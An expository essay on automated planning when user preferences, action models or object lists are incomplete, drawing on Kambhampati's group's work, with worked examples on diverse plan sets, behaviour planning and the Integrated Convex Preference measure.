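# What an autonomous planner does not know: incomplete preferences, incomplete action models and unknown objects

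## What planners are usually assumed to know, and three ways the assumption fails

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out a course of action before anyone acts. A planner is a program that takes a description of the present situation, a list of available actions and a set of goals, and computes which actions to take and in what order. Subbarao Kambhampati's *Soft Constraints & Incomplete Models* (2007) lists uses ranging from planning missions for rovers and telescopes to routing paper through a copier.

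Most planners start with a full description of what each action does, which objects exist and what the user wants. When people take part in the planning, any of this information may be missing, and Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University named each gap. *Preference incompleteness* means that the planner has only partial or no information about how the user ranks the plans that reach the goal. *Model incompleteness* means that it lacks some of the facts about what its actions require and change. *Object incompleteness* means that it lacks information about which objects exist or where they are, though its goals may concern them.

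### Classical planning

In classical planning, the simplest form of the problem, a *state* is a list of the statements that are true at one moment. Any statement not on the list counts as false. Suppose a robot with a single gripper has to carry a ball from room A to room B. In the initial state, the robot is in A, the ball is in A, and the gripper is empty. The goal is for the ball to be in B. A goal fixes only part of the final state, so the robot can end up in either room.

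An action has *preconditions*, which must hold before the robot can carry it out, *add effects*, which are the statements the action makes true, and *delete effects*, which are the statements it makes false. The example needs only three actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the ball in A | robot in A, ball in A, gripper empty | holding the ball | ball in A, gripper empty |
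| Move from A to B | robot in A | robot in B | robot in A |
| Put down the ball in B | robot in B, holding the ball | ball in B, gripper empty | holding the ball |

*Planning with Incomplete User Preferences and Domain Models*, Tuan Anh Nguyen's 2014 dissertation from Kambhampati's group, gives the rule for applying an action *a* in a state *s*. If *s* contains every precondition of *a*, written Pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, the next state is (*s* \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*), which is *s* with the delete effects removed and the add effects added. If a precondition is missing, the usual convention is that the whole plan fails.

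A *plan* is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions are satisfied when it starts and the final state contains every goal. "Pick up, move, put down" is a plan, but "move, pick up, put down" is not, because the move leaves the robot and the ball in different rooms.

The *action model*, or domain model, describes all the actions. The modeller writes each action once in a general form, such as "pick up ball *b* in room *r*", rather than separately for every ball and room. Before searching for a plan, the planner fills in *b* and *r* with the objects on its list, so no action or plan can involve a ball that isn't listed.

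Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only moderately with the size of the input. For a long time this difficulty was the main obstacle. Older programs took minutes to find plans of six to ten actions, but by the time Kambhampati looked back over a decade of progress in *Incomplete Domain Models, Uncertain Users, Unending Planning & Open Worlds*, planners could produce plans of a hundred actions in seconds. He credited better heuristics, which are quick estimates of how far a state is from the goal. Planners often get these estimates by solving an easier problem in which actions never make a true fact false. They compute the estimates from the action model, without hand-written advice about the domain, so a mistake in the model affects the search as well as the final plan.

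### Four assumptions, and the people who break them

This speed depends on what the planner has been given. Kambhampati lists four assumptions: the action descriptions are complete, the user's preferences are fully specified, all the objects in the world are known from the start, and planning happens once. Under these assumptions, planning is pure inference from the input, so the planner never has to ask anyone a question or gather more information from the world.

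Some extensions of classical planning handle actions that take time, while others handle actions with chance outcomes, continuous quantities or states that the robot can only partly observe. These extensions let a model express more, but most don't handle missing information, so somebody must still write the whole model. A planner for chance outcomes, for instance, normally requires the probabilities. In his 2007 slides, Kambhampati accordingly drew the completeness of the model as a separate axis from the complexity of the world it describes.

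The assumption about preferences fails because users are uncertain about what they want or have not said it. If the user states an objective, a traditional planner looks for the best plan by that standard. If she states none, it treats her as indifferent and returns any plan that works. Nguyen objects that she may have preferences the planner doesn't know. A traveller who asks for a trip to another city may care about the airline, the departure time, the airport, the length of the journey and the fare, and may have mentioned none of them. Or the planner may know that she cares about time and money but not how much of one she would give up for the other. Nguyen grants that some cases are easy, such as a flight between two nearby cities, where the user probably cares only about the price. In other cases, the plan that the program calls optimal may not be the best one for this user.

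Action descriptions contain errors because people write them, and the work is long and easy to get wrong. Kambhampati suggests treating the descriptions as merely "nominal", since they may be missing preconditions and effects. The talk *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* (2011) attributes the difficulty of writing a complete description to human error and lack of domain knowledge, and adds that learning one automatically is also very challenging. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020), a thesis on inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour, argues that complete and correct models may be too strong an assumption for realistic domains. In the gripper example, the modeller may have forgotten, or never known, that the gripper can lift only light balls. The plan in the table above would then fail when executed, even though it is correct according to the model.

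The third assumption fails in what planning researchers call an open world. Kambhampati's example is urban search and rescue. A robot must travel from one end of a hallway to the other, and it should also report the location of any wounded people in the rooms along the way. Nobody knows whether there are any wounded people or which rooms they are in. In a classical state, anything not listed is false, so a planner that follows this convention infers that there is nobody to report and sends the robot straight down the hallway. Searching every room before planning would complete the list, but it requires a lot of sensing. The group's solution is the open world quantified goal, which specifies both what to do about objects not yet known and the sensing that would find them.

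In practice, a planner has to plan more than once, because people revise their requests and the world changes while the robot is moving. Kambhampati counts this "continual revision" among the broken assumptions but does not treat it as a fourth kind of incompleteness. That seems right, because a planner with perfect information today may still need a new plan tomorrow if the situation changes, which is a different problem from never having had the information.

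### Where the three-way division comes from

The general idea predates this three-way division. In *Model-Lite Planning for the Web Age Masses*, Kambhampati (2007) argued that planning research had concentrated on producing plans efficiently from complete models and on making those models richer. In many domains, he argued, the first bottleneck is getting a model at all, and the work of modelling makes planners unusable however fast they run. He proposed *model-lite planning*, which requires less work from the modeller but may do less for the user.

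In a lecture in October of the same year, Kambhampati gave examples. Most web services come with very little formal description of what they do, and most workflows (fixed sequences of office or computing tasks) come with little information about why one step must precede another. He also described how much the incompleteness can vary. A modeller may have left out a couple of preconditions or effects, or some of the user's preferences, or she may know only the types of input and output each service has. He expected a program with so little information to help in more modest ways, for example by criticising people's plans and detecting some of the mistakes in them, without being able to certify that a plan is correct.

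That lecture named two kinds of missing detail, "action models" and "cost/utility models", but not unknown objects. Kambhampati's later talk on uncertain users and open worlds covered all three, as "preference incompleteness", "model incompleteness" and "world/object incompleteness". He gave it at two invitation-only workshops of the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM) in Los Angeles, held on 18–20 October 2010 according to IPAM's announcement, *Machine Reasoning Workshops III & IV* (2010). The US Office of Naval Research funded the work, partly under a project called "Model-lite Planning".

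The three categories appear on a slide headed "Our Contributions", with the group's papers listed under each: two on preferences, from 2007 and 2009, a 2010 workshop paper on robust plans, and three on open world goals. So the division began as a way of arranging one group's results. Kambhampati did not derive it from a general account of what a planner can fail to know, or argue that the list is exhaustive. It may still be a good division, but its origin is a reason to test it on cases the group did not have in mind.

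Kambhampati (2011), in *PLANNINGofPLANNING*, a summer school lecture given the following June, repeated the three names and defined a model as incomplete when there is not enough domain knowledge to verify that a plan is correct or optimal. The first two gaps fit this definition, since checking that a plan will work requires the full action model and checking that it is the best requires the preferences. Unknown objects fit less well, because part of what is missing is the list of goals against which to check the plan.

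He also said that interest in model-lite planning was quite old. Hierarchical planning, in which a program breaks large tasks into smaller ones, was originally meant to allow incomplete models of the lower-level actions. Case-based planning was meant to piece together old plans without a full account of why they had worked.

Two dissertations then covered different parts of the subject. Nguyen, whose committee Kambhampati chaired, wrote about incomplete preferences and action models. His formal definition of a planning problem takes the set of objects as given, so it doesn't cover unknown objects. Another of Kambhampati's students, Kartik Talamadupula, who worked on human-robot teams, covered goals about unknown objects in his dissertation, along with replanning and changes to the model.

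A later tutorial compares how often the gaps occur. Kambhampati and Talamadupula (2015), in *Human-in-the-Loop Planning & Decision Support*, describe incomplete preferences as arising "most of the time" and incomplete dynamics, their term for an incomplete action model, as arising "sometimes". They classify four kinds of system in this way:

| System | Preferences | Action model |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that advises a crowd of people making a plan | incomplete | incomplete |
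| Human-robot team in search and rescue | incomplete | incomplete (open world) |
| Robot that keeps out of a person's way at home | incomplete | complete |
| MAPGEN, a NASA system whose users edit the plans | incomplete | complete |

This is the judgement of two experienced researchers on a handful of systems, including two of their own, rather than a survey. The ordering is still plausible, because an engineer can describe a robot's actions once for everybody, whereas preferences vary from user to user and often from day to day. The table also shows that the division was not yet settled, since unknown objects have no column of their own and Kambhampati and Talamadupula put the open world under incomplete dynamics.

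### Four tasks, and the case against waiting

Kambhampati sets the same four tasks for each gap. The first is to mark out what is missing. The second is to decide what counts as a solution, since the program may no longer be able to compute "the best plan" or "a plan that is sure to work". The third is to build a planner that finds solutions of the new kind, and Kambhampati advises adapting existing planners to keep their speed gains. The fourth is to learn over time, so that the gap shrinks.

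| Task | Preferences | Action model | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark out what is missing | the features of a plan that may matter to the user | possible preconditions and effects | open world quantified goals |
| Decide what counts as a solution | a set of different plans to choose from | one robust plan, likely to work despite the gaps | a plan that includes some sensing |
| Build a planner | adapt an existing one | adapt an existing one | adapt an existing one |
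| Learn over time | from interaction with the user | from carrying out plans | none listed |

A robot following a plan that includes sensing already finds out about objects as it carries out the plan, which helps explain the empty cell in the last row.

Most of the difficulty lies in the first task, because a modeller can mark a possible precondition only if they suspect it may exist. Kambhampati quoted the distinction that Donald Rumsfeld drew, as US Secretary of Defense, between the things we know we do not know and the things we do not know we do not know. Annotations can cover only the first kind. If nobody suspects an error, it gets no mark, and the planner uses the faulty description as if it were correct.

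Kambhampati argues that a planner must be able to maintain an incomplete model and work with it, "pending learning". He says it is often not feasible to wait for a learning program to fill in the gaps, or for the person writing the model to find time to finish it, and that the model may never become complete.

Nguyen points out that users often cannot put off their decisions, and that the learning programs he cites need records of successful plans or experience of carrying plans out. The second seems to me the stronger reason not to wait for a complete model, because where no such records exist, somebody has to act on the incomplete model to produce them.

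Nguyen and Kambhampati both accept that the argument does not apply everywhere. Nguyen names NASA missions and factory floors as places where a detailed model is both necessary and feasible. Kambhampati told his summer school that he was not arguing against "model-intensive" planning and that no one should send a rover to Mars without first getting as good a model as possible. A lighter model saves the modeller work, but Kambhampati warned in 2007 that it may make the planning itself harder.

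### A missing fact is not a random outcome

Nguyen uses the example of a gripper to explain why it is a mistake to treat an incomplete action model as a kind of chance. If the modeller does not know whether picking up a ball will succeed, giving the action a probability of success and using a planner built for chance outcomes is the wrong approach.

Suppose the modeller is unsure whether the gripper can lift heavy balls, and so whether "the ball is light" is a precondition of picking one up. The planner may know that a particular ball is heavy but not whether weight matters to the action. The gripper's design fixes the answer, so attempts to lift heavy balls will either all fail or all succeed.

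Suppose instead that the gripper is strong enough but slips half the time, independently of earlier attempts. Trying again then helps, and the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − (1/2)³, or 7/8. But if the modeller thinks it equally likely that the gripper can and cannot lift heavy balls, the probability of success is 1/2 whether the plan has one attempt, three or a hundred.

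A planner that confuses the two will therefore add needless retries to its plans and greatly overrate them. The useful precaution against a missing fact is an action that does not depend on that fact, such as pushing the ball along the floor.

We also learn different amounts from a failure in the two cases. We learn very little when a gripper that sometimes slips drops a ball, but if the only doubt is whether weight matters, one failure with a heavy ball settles the question for every heavy ball. This is because, in Nguyen's formulation, all actions that come from the same general description share the same true preconditions and effects.

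A planner can still use probabilities for missing facts. Kambhampati proposed in 2007 to view incompleteness as a form of uncertainty, and a modeller can say that she thinks a precondition 90 per cent likely. That number measures her belief about which model is true, which is settled before the plan starts and does not change while it runs. The two kinds of uncertainty can also occur together. Nguyen cites a line of research going back to 1973 on decision problems in which the outcomes are random and the planner knows their probabilities only imprecisely, for instance as lying between two bounds. One example is a gripper that slips at a fixed but unknown rate, where trying again may help but does not change the rate.

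## When nothing is known about the user's preferences

Suppose a courier firm has to take a parcel from town A to town B, and the customer hasn't said how. If she has no preference, every valid plan is optimal for her, and a second plan would only waste her time. But she may rank the plans in a way that nobody has told the planner. Any single plan it offers is then a guess, which could fall anywhere in her ranking.

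Traditional planners assume that a user who states no preferences has none. In his 2010 workshop talk, Kambhampati called this a "closed world" assumption about preferences, by analogy with treating unlisted facts as false. He compared planning for unknown preferences to answering a search query, where the search engine returns results that are close to the query but different from each other.

The planner can't simply list every plan. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2011) points out that finding even one plan often takes a lot of computation, and that a user may be unable to inspect a large number of them. Their planner therefore looks for the set of *k* plans most likely to include one the user wants, where *k* is a small fixed number. Nguyen's dissertation describes this as replacing an incomplete ranking of plans with a complete ranking of plan sets.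 Ranking the sets is difficult because the planner doesn't know what the user likes.

### How far apart two plans are

Nguyen and colleagues rank sets of plans by the distance δ between the plans in each set, where δ ranges from 0 to 1. They compute δ from parts that plans have in any domain.

The simplest basis is the actions. If A(*p*) is the set of actions in plan *p*, then

δ(*p*, *q*) = 1 − |A(*p*) ∩ A(*q*)| / |A(*p*) ∪ A(*q*)|.

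In the paper's example, one plan uses the actions {a1, a2, a3} and another uses {a1, a2, a4}. The plans share two of the four distinct actions, so the distance between them is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

The distance between plans can also be based on their *causal links*. A causal link records that one action makes a statement true and a later action needs it. Links from the initial state and links to the goals count too. The formula is the same, with the set of links C(*p*) in place of A(*p*). The two plans above share three links, and each has two that the other lacks, so the distance is 1 − 3/7 = 4/7. This is slightly greater than the distance based on A(*p*) because a3 and a4 contribute differently to reaching the goals.

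The distance can also compare the states that the plans pass through. For two states *s* and *t*, let Δ(*s*, *t*) = 1 − |*s* ∩ *t*| / |*s* ∪ *t*|. If the longer plan passes through states *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and the shorter through *t*₁ to *t*ₘ, then

δ(*p*, *q*) = [Δ(*s*₁, *t*₁) + … + Δ(*s*ₘ, *t*ₘ) + (*n* − *m*)] / *n*.

The formula above counts each leftover state of the longer plan as a full unit of difference. An alternative formula assumes the shorter plan's agent stays in its final state, and compares the leftover states with that state. In the same example, a third plan shares no action with the first, so their action distance is 1. Their state distance is 13/18 (about 0.72) by the formula above, but 0.5 by the alternative.

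Action distance requires only the names of the actions. State distance requires a way to simulate the plans, but it can compare plans of different kinds, such as a fixed sequence and a policy that reacts to chance outcomes. Comparing causal links requires the action model. Kambhampati adds that the choice of measure may depend on what the plans are for. If an engine that combines web services needs a backup plan in case a service fails, a plan that uses different services is useful regardless of anyone's preferences. When the user's tastes are unknown, distance is only a proxy for the differences the user cares about.

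Nguyen and colleagues consider measuring the diversity of a set of plans by the minimum, maximum or average distance between pairs, and they choose the minimum for their planners. The average could hide a duplicate. If three plans have pairwise distances of 0, 1 and 1, the average is 0.67 even though two of the plans are the same. Their task, *d*DISTANT*k*SET, is to find a set of exactly *k* valid plans in which every pair is at least *d* apart.

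### Does a varied set contain a favourite?

The case for distance runs as follows.

1. Users care about high-level features of a plan, such as its cost or duration, and these depend on its actions, states and causal links.
2. Plans that are similar in those basic elements are therefore likely to be close in the features that matter to the user.
3. Plans that differ in the basic elements are less likely to be equally preferred, and so more likely to stand at different levels of her ranking.
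4. A set with plans from different levels is more likely to include one from the top.
5. The planner should therefore look for plans that are far apart.

Nguyen and colleagues assume the step from different elements to different levels, though a weaker conclusion does follow from their earlier claims. If similar pairs of plans are equally preferred more often than pairs in general, dissimilar pairs must be equally preferred less often. But the effect may be tiny, particularly if most pairs are dissimilar. Two plans can also be at the same level without being equally preferred, since a user may be unable to compare them.

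Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the claim about levels with five plans. Plans p1 and p2 tie at the top, p3 and p4 are on the second level, and p5 is at the bottom. If the planner picks two plans at random from a single level, the only possible pairs are {p1, p2} and {p3, p4}, so the chance of including a top plan is 1/2. If it picks them from different levels, six of the eight possible pairs include p1 or p2, so the chance is 3/4.

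That comparison overstates the advantage of the varied set, because a planner that ignores levels wouldn't keep to one level. It would draw from all ten pairs, seven of which include a top plan, so the improvement is from 7/10 to 3/4.

A small change to the example reverses the result. Suppose the user ranks p3 above p4, putting them on different levels. Six of the nine pairs from different levels now include a top plan, which is 2/3, less than the 7/10 for a random pair. The rule now excludes only {p1, p2}, a pair that was certain to succeed. Suppose instead that two plans out of a hundred tie at the top and the other 98 tie below them. A random pair then includes a top plan about 4 per cent of the time, while a pair from different levels always does. Variety therefore helps most when many mediocre plans tie. This is plausible in planning, where a problem may have thousands of plans that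 are trivial variations on each other, but it depends on the problem and the user.

Nguyen and colleagues also describe a looser aim, that some plan in the set should be close to the one the user wants. Distance serves this aim better. If the planner keeps adding plans that are at least *d* from all those in the set until no more qualify, every plan left out is less than *d* from one in the set. This requires a large enough *k*, and closeness is still measured by actions, states or links.

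The courier firm example shows how much that differs from closeness in what the user cares about. Suppose the firm has two identical vans in A and can use two roads to B, a fast toll road and a slow free one. Each plan has three actions: load the parcel, drive, and unload it. The state lists where the vans and the parcel are.

| Pair of plans | Action distance | State distance | Causal-link distance | Difference to the customer |
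|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van 1 or van 2, both by the toll road | 1 | 0.77 | 1 | none |
| Van 1 by the toll road or by the free road | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | price and time of arrival |

The first two plans have no action in common, because loading van 1 and loading van 2 are different actions, but the customer has no reason to care which van comes. The other two plans use different roads, which gives her a choice that matters. Yet on every basis, the distance is greater between the plans with different vans. If the planner requires an action distance of at least 0.6, it will accept that pair and reject the pair with different roads. Kambhampati gave a similar warning about users known to care only about duration and cost, because a diverse set of plans may not differ on either.

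### Adding distance to existing planners

Nguyen and colleagues adapted two existing planners to the task. GP-CSP, which Do and Kambhampati published in 2001, turns planning into a constraint satisfaction problem, where a solver must give each variable a value without violating any constraint. Each variable stands for a fact at one step of the plan. Its value is the action that makes the fact true, a marker that the fact carries over from an earlier step, or a marker that the fact is false.

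Nguyen and colleagues obtained several plans by adding a constraint that each new plan be at least a distance *d* from the others. The constraint translates each solution back into actions, states or causal links before measuring the distance. Counting the variables on which two solutions differ wouldn't be enough, because different assignments may use the same set of actions.

They tried this in two ways. The parallel version makes *k* copies of the problem, links every pair of copies with a constraint, and solves them all together. The greedy version finds one plan, then another at least *d* from it, and so on, which keeps each problem small. An unlucky early choice can mean that no remaining plan is far enough from those already found, but the greedy version still solved significantly more problems than the parallel version, so they used it for the remaining tests.

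The tests ran six logistics problems on a Pentium 4 computer with 512 MB of memory, with *d* from 0.01 to 0.95 and *k* increasing from 2 until the planner failed. GP-CSP solved 237 combinations of *d* and *k* with action distance, 462 with state distance and 565 with causal-link distance. Action distance was the hardest to enforce, but enforcing it also tended to produce plans that differed by the other two measures. Sets that met a given threshold for action distance averaged 1.26 times that threshold in state distance and 1.98 times in causal-link distance, while sets chosen by state distance averaged only 0.49 times their threshold in action distance. The sets were small, and at *d* = 0.5 GP-CSP found two or more plans by action distance in only one of the six problems.

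As a baseline, Nguyen and colleagues had the solver try values in random order, without requiring a minimum distance between plans. On the hardest problem, this took about 6,100 seconds per plan, compared with 179 to 232 seconds with the distance constraints. They also report that the greedy method's sets were on average 4.25, 7.31 and 2.79 times as diverse when measured by actions, states and links, respectively. These ratios overstate the difference, because they compare the highest threshold that the greedy method could reach for any set with an average over all the random sets.

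The other planner, LPG, handles larger problems. It starts with a flawed partial plan and repairs it by adding or removing actions, choosing each repair by its estimated cost. The modified version, LPG-d, adds a penalty for similarity to a reference plan it has already found. LPG estimates the effect of a repair by working out which further actions it would require, ignoring some of the interactions between them. The penalty is proportional to the number of these actions that are in the reference plan but not yet in the current one. The reference is the plan that can already be grouped with the most other sufficiently different plans, and the penalty increases if the search keeps producing plans that are too similar. Each new search begins from an earlier plan with some actions removed at random.

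Nguyen and colleagues noticed that two plans can score as diverse because one is much longer. For example, a plan of four actions and the same plan with six needless actions added share four actions out of ten, so their distance is 0.6, all of it from the added actions. One variant of LPG-d therefore requires each plan to contribute at least a third of the threshold *d* to the distance.

They tested that variant on 266 combinations of *d*, from 0.05 to 0.95, and *k*, from 2 to 32, with a limit of 300 seconds. On the largest problem in DriverLog, a benchmark about drivers and trucks, it solved 109 combinations, or 41 per cent, in an average of 163 seconds. These included sets of ten plans for *d* up to 0.4, and a pair of plans 0.95 apart. On the largest Satellite problem it solved 211, or 79 per cent, mostly in under ten seconds. Part of this success is due to LPG, which makes random choices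 and so tends to find different plans on different runs. On one logistics problem, running ordinary LPG until it found enough distinct plans solved 78 combinations, compared with 128 for LPG-d.

These results show that a planner of that period could often find plans that were far apart. They don't show whether a user would have wanted any of the plans, because the experiments measured solving time and the distance between plans, and nobody chose among them.

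### From distances to features

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) credits the 2007 version of this work as the first diverse planning method that needed no domain-specific knowledge. Later researchers tried to control the quality of the plans as well. In 2014, Roberts and colleagues gave a planner one search queue for cost and another for diversity, but according to *Behaviour Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2024), the two interfered with each other. In 2016, Vadlamudi and Kambhampati separated the two tasks by first generating many plans within a cost limit and then selecting a diverse subset. The cost limit prevents plans from counting as diverse just because they contain unnecessary actions, but it also assumes that the user doesn't want an expensive plan.

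Top-k planning, which *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) traces to 2014, finds the *k* lowest-cost plans. Top-quality planning finds all plans up to a given cost. Either can supply the large collection for the first phase. On their own, though, they suit a user whose preferences are largely known, because they rank plans by cost and the lowest-cost plans may be nearly identical.

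*Behaviour Planning* redefines diversity in terms of features that the modeller considers important. Abdelwahed and colleagues object that a distance function compares two plans with a single number, which doesn't show how they differ. For a team of rovers collecting samples, the features might be the number of rovers used and the order in which they collect soil, rock and images. The features are the dimensions of a grid, each cell is a *behaviour*, and the diversity of a set of plans is the number of different behaviours in it.

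Their rover example has two sets of three plans. The set with the higher action distance, 0.81, covers only two behaviours, while the set that scores 0.55 covers three. This is the same problem as in the example of the two vans, but with figures computed from plans.

Their larger experiment suggests that such cases are common. They used a planner called FI, which repeatedly finds a plan and then forbids it and its reorderings. On 393 tasks, FI's first five plans covered 1,301 behaviours in total, while five plans selected for their action distance covered 1,256. With a looser cost limit and 428 tasks, the first five plans covered 1,455 and those selected for distance covered 1,471. Selecting plans for action distance therefore made almost no difference to coverage of the features that the researchers had named. Both versions did better than a top-k planner, which covered 973 behaviours under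 the first cost limit and 1,057 under the looser one.

Abdelwahed and colleagues' planner, Forbid Behaviour Iterative (FBI), finds a plan, identifies its behaviour and forbids that whole behaviour before searching again. When they asked for five plans of optimal length, FBI covered about 4.4 behaviours per task, against 3.4 for FI, on the 183 tasks that both solved. But FBI solved only 213 of the 1,450 tasks, while FI solved 587. When they allowed plans of up to twice the optimal length, FBI solved 65 and FI solved 631. The comparison of behaviours also favours FBI because it was built to increase the number of behaviours covered.

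*Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (Abdelwahed, Toniolo and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to problems where the planner has no written action model, only a simulator that returns the next state. The user's features become logical formulas about the course of a plan, and the search abandons any path whose behaviour it has already found. When asked for five plans, this version covered 452 behaviours on 104 problems, against 252 for a simple version that only avoided repeating whole plans. However, it took about ten times as long and solved only 108 problems, against 201 for the simple version. Abdelwahed and colleagues attribute the low number of problems solved partly to searching without heuristics.

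The work of 2026 is mostly about new uses. In *From Stories to Cities to Games*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2026) generated versions of the Aladdin story that differ in who marries whom, and land-use plans for the town of St Andrews that differ in their scores for sustainability and diversity. Acting as their own domain experts, they chose the features they thought an author or town planner would want. *Polyscene*, from October, uses no goal. An analyst names the outcomes of interest, such as which countries are at war, and the program returns one chain of events for every combination of outcomes it can reach within a limit. With six countries and at most five events, Abdelwahed and colleagues found eight such chains.

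*Polyscene* also defines the task generally, as finding at most *k* plans within a cost limit that maximise some measure of diversity or bring it above a threshold. Such measures include the minimum distance used in the earlier work and the number of behaviours. Both can be computed from generic features, and most of the experiments with FBI used features such as plan length and the order in which a plan achieves its goals. But naming features helps most when they are the ones the user cares about, and a modeller who can name those already knows part of the user's preferences. For the courier's customer, they would be price and time of arrival. If only the relative weights of these two criteria are unknown, a planner can judge a set of plans by the value the customer can expect from the best plan in it, which the Integrated Convex Preference (ICP) measures.

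## When the user's criteria are known but their weights are not

Suppose the courier's customer now says she cares only about delivery time and price, but can't say how much of one she would give up for the other. Knowing these criteria is enough to solve the problem of the two identical vans. Two plans with the same delivery time and price are worth the same to her, even if they have no action in common, so the planner has no reason to offer both.

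Nguyen and colleagues write the value of a plan *p* as

V(*p*, *w*) = *w* · time(*p*) + (1 − *w*) · cost(*p*).

Lower values are better, since she wants less of both. The trade-off weight *w* lies between 0 and 1, and she would pay up to *w*/(1 − *w*) units of cost to save one unit of time. If time is in hours and cost in pounds, *w* = 0.5 means that an hour is worth £1 to her, and *w* = 0.75 means £3. The planner doesn't know *w*, but it has a probability distribution *h*(*w*) over its possible values. Nguyen and colleagues suggest starting with a uniform distribution if there is no information about *w*, and revising it as the user makes choices.

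### The Pareto set and the convex hull

One plan *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both criteria and better on at least one. The *Pareto set* contains every plan that no other plan dominates. Nguyen and colleagues use an example with seven plans. I have added the weights for which each plan is the best.

| Plan | Time | Cost | Dominated by | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 4 | 25 | none | *w* is above 0.769 |
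| p2 | 6 | 22 | none | never |
| p3 | 7 | 15 | none | *w* is between 0.667 and 0.769 |
| p4 | 8 | 20 | p3 | never |
| p5 | 10 | 12 | none | never |
| p6 | 11 | 14 | p5 | never |
| p7 | 12 | 5 | none | *w* is below 0.667 |

Offering the whole Pareto set would be the safe choice. *Scheduling with Multiple Performance Measures*, a 1986 paper on ordering jobs on a single machine, points out that this set contains every solution that could be optimal for any cost function of the chosen criteria. But the set, like a list of every plan, can take a great deal of computation to find and be hard to present, as Nguyen and colleagues note.

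The Pareto set can be very large even for a simple journey. Suppose a journey has ten legs, and the customer can pay £1 to save one minute on the first leg, £2 to save two minutes on the second, £4 to save four on the third, and so on up to £512. Each of the 1,024 combinations has a different price and duration, and none dominates another. No customer will read a list that long, and a planner that runs one search per plan would need 1,024 searches to produce it.

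The formula for V shortens the list. If the customer really has a fixed exchange rate between time and money, she wants every upgrade when a minute is worth more than £1 to her and none when it is worth less. Only two of the 1,024 plans matter. (At exactly £1 a minute all the plans tie, so these two still suffice.)

In general, the plans that matter are the corners of the *lower convex hull*. On a graph of cost against time, this is the line a string would form if pulled tight around the lower left of the points. In the seven-plan example, the corners are p1, p3 and p7. Their values are 25 − 21*w*, 15 − 8*w* and 5 + 7*w*, so p7 and p3 tie at *w* = 2/3, and p3 and p1 tie at *w* = 10/13. So p7 is best for a customer who values an hour at less than £2, p1 for one who values it at more than £3.33, and p3 for anyone in between.

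Plan p5 is in the Pareto set but not on the hull, so a customer would never choose it, whatever her exchange rate between money and time. Moving from p7 to p5 saves two hours for £7, or £3.50 an hour. A customer willing to pay that much would choose p3 instead, which saves three more hours for only another £3.

### The expected value of a set

Even the hull may contain more plans than the user wants to read, so the planner needs a way to compare small sets. Carlyle, Fowler and colleagues (2003), in *Quantitative comparison of approximate solution sets for Bi-criteria optimization problems*, introduced a score called the Integrated Preference Functional (IPF), which turns a set of solutions and a distribution of weights into one number. The Integrated Convex Preference (ICP) is the special case in which the value is a weighted sum:

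ICP(*P*) = ∫₀¹ *h*(*w*) · min V(*p*, *w*) d*w*,

where the minimum is over the plans *p* in the set *P*. For each possible weight, the user picks the best plan in the set, and ICP averages the resulting values. A lower score is better.

To compute it, the planner divides the range from 0 to 1 at the weights where the best plan changes. With a uniform distribution, the three hull plans score

∫ (5 + 7*w*) d*w* from 0 to 2/3, plus ∫ (15 − 8*w*) d*w* from 2/3 to 10/13, plus ∫ (25 − 21*w*) d*w* from 10/13 to 1.

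This is 4.89 + 0.95 + 1.48, or about 7.32. The same calculation for smaller sets gives the following scores.

| Set | ICP |
|---|---|
| p7 | 8.50 |
| p3 and p7 | 7.67 |
| p1 and p7 | 7.36 |
| p1, p3 and p7 | 7.32 |
| all seven plans | 7.32 |

Adding p1 to p7 improves the score by 1.14, while adding p3 to those two improves it by only 0.04. A planner that can offer only two plans should choose the extremes. ICP always has diminishing returns of this kind. At any weight, a new plan helps only by as much as it improves on the best plan already in the set, and that amount can't increase as the set grows.

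The value of a choice also depends on how much the planner knows. If *h*(*w*) is a triangle that peaks at 0.2, which means the customer probably cares more about price, adding p1 to p7 is worth only about 0.27.

Adding a plan never makes ICP worse, and ICP doesn't measure the effort of reading a longer list, so the limit *k* on the number of plans has to be set separately. In this example, someone who saw the scores might reasonably stop at two plans.

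A set with a lower ICP is not always more likely to contain the better plan for a weight drawn at random, though Nguyen and colleagues also claim that it is. Suppose one set has three plans with times and costs of (0, 10), (3, 3) and (10, 0), and another has the single plan (2.2, 2.2). With uniform weights, the three plans have the lower ICP, 2.1 against 2.2, but the single plan is better for every weight between 0.22 and 0.78, or 56 per cent of weights. The three plans score better on average because they do much better when the weight is near 0 or 1.

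### Three ways to search for a good set

A planner can't compare sets this way until it has found some plans. Nguyen and colleagues tried three methods of finding them.

**Sampling** draws *k* weights from *h*(*w*), searches for the best plan for each, and removes duplicates and dominated plans. It works with any planner that can minimise a weighted sum. But it chooses weights without regard to which plans exist, so many of them may lead to the same plan. In the seven-plan example, every weight below 0.667 leads to p7, so about two thirds of the searches return that plan.

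With ten uniform draws, sampling misses p3 about 34 per cent of the time and p1 about 7 per cent. Missing p3 hardly matters, because it adds little to the other two plans. A plan that is best for only a narrow range of weights usually adds little to ICP, because its advantage over neighbouring plans has little range in which to grow. The main drawback of sampling here is therefore wasted search time.

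Nguyen and colleagues also object that sampling ignores the plans already found. Suppose it has found p2 and p5, and the next weight is 0.8. The best plan for that weight is p1, which brings ICP to 10.05, but adding p7 instead would have brought it to about 7.7, a better value. A planner that always found the best plan for each weight would never have returned p2 or p5, so the objection applies to planners that return a fairly good plan instead, as most do on large problems.

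The **sequential** method builds the set one plan at a time, looking for the plan that most lowers the ICP of the whole set. Nguyen and colleagues warn that it depends heavily on its first plans. In their example, it starts with p2, adds p5, and ends up far from the best set. This, too, requires an imperfect search, because the best plan to add to p2 is p7, which gives an ICP of about 7.7, compared with 10.4 for p5. An exact search starting from an empty set would choose p7, then p1, then p3, which gives the best possible set at every size.

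The **hybrid** method samples a few weights to get some good plans from different parts of the hull, then adds plans sequentially. It can fail if the first searches leave too little time for the rest.

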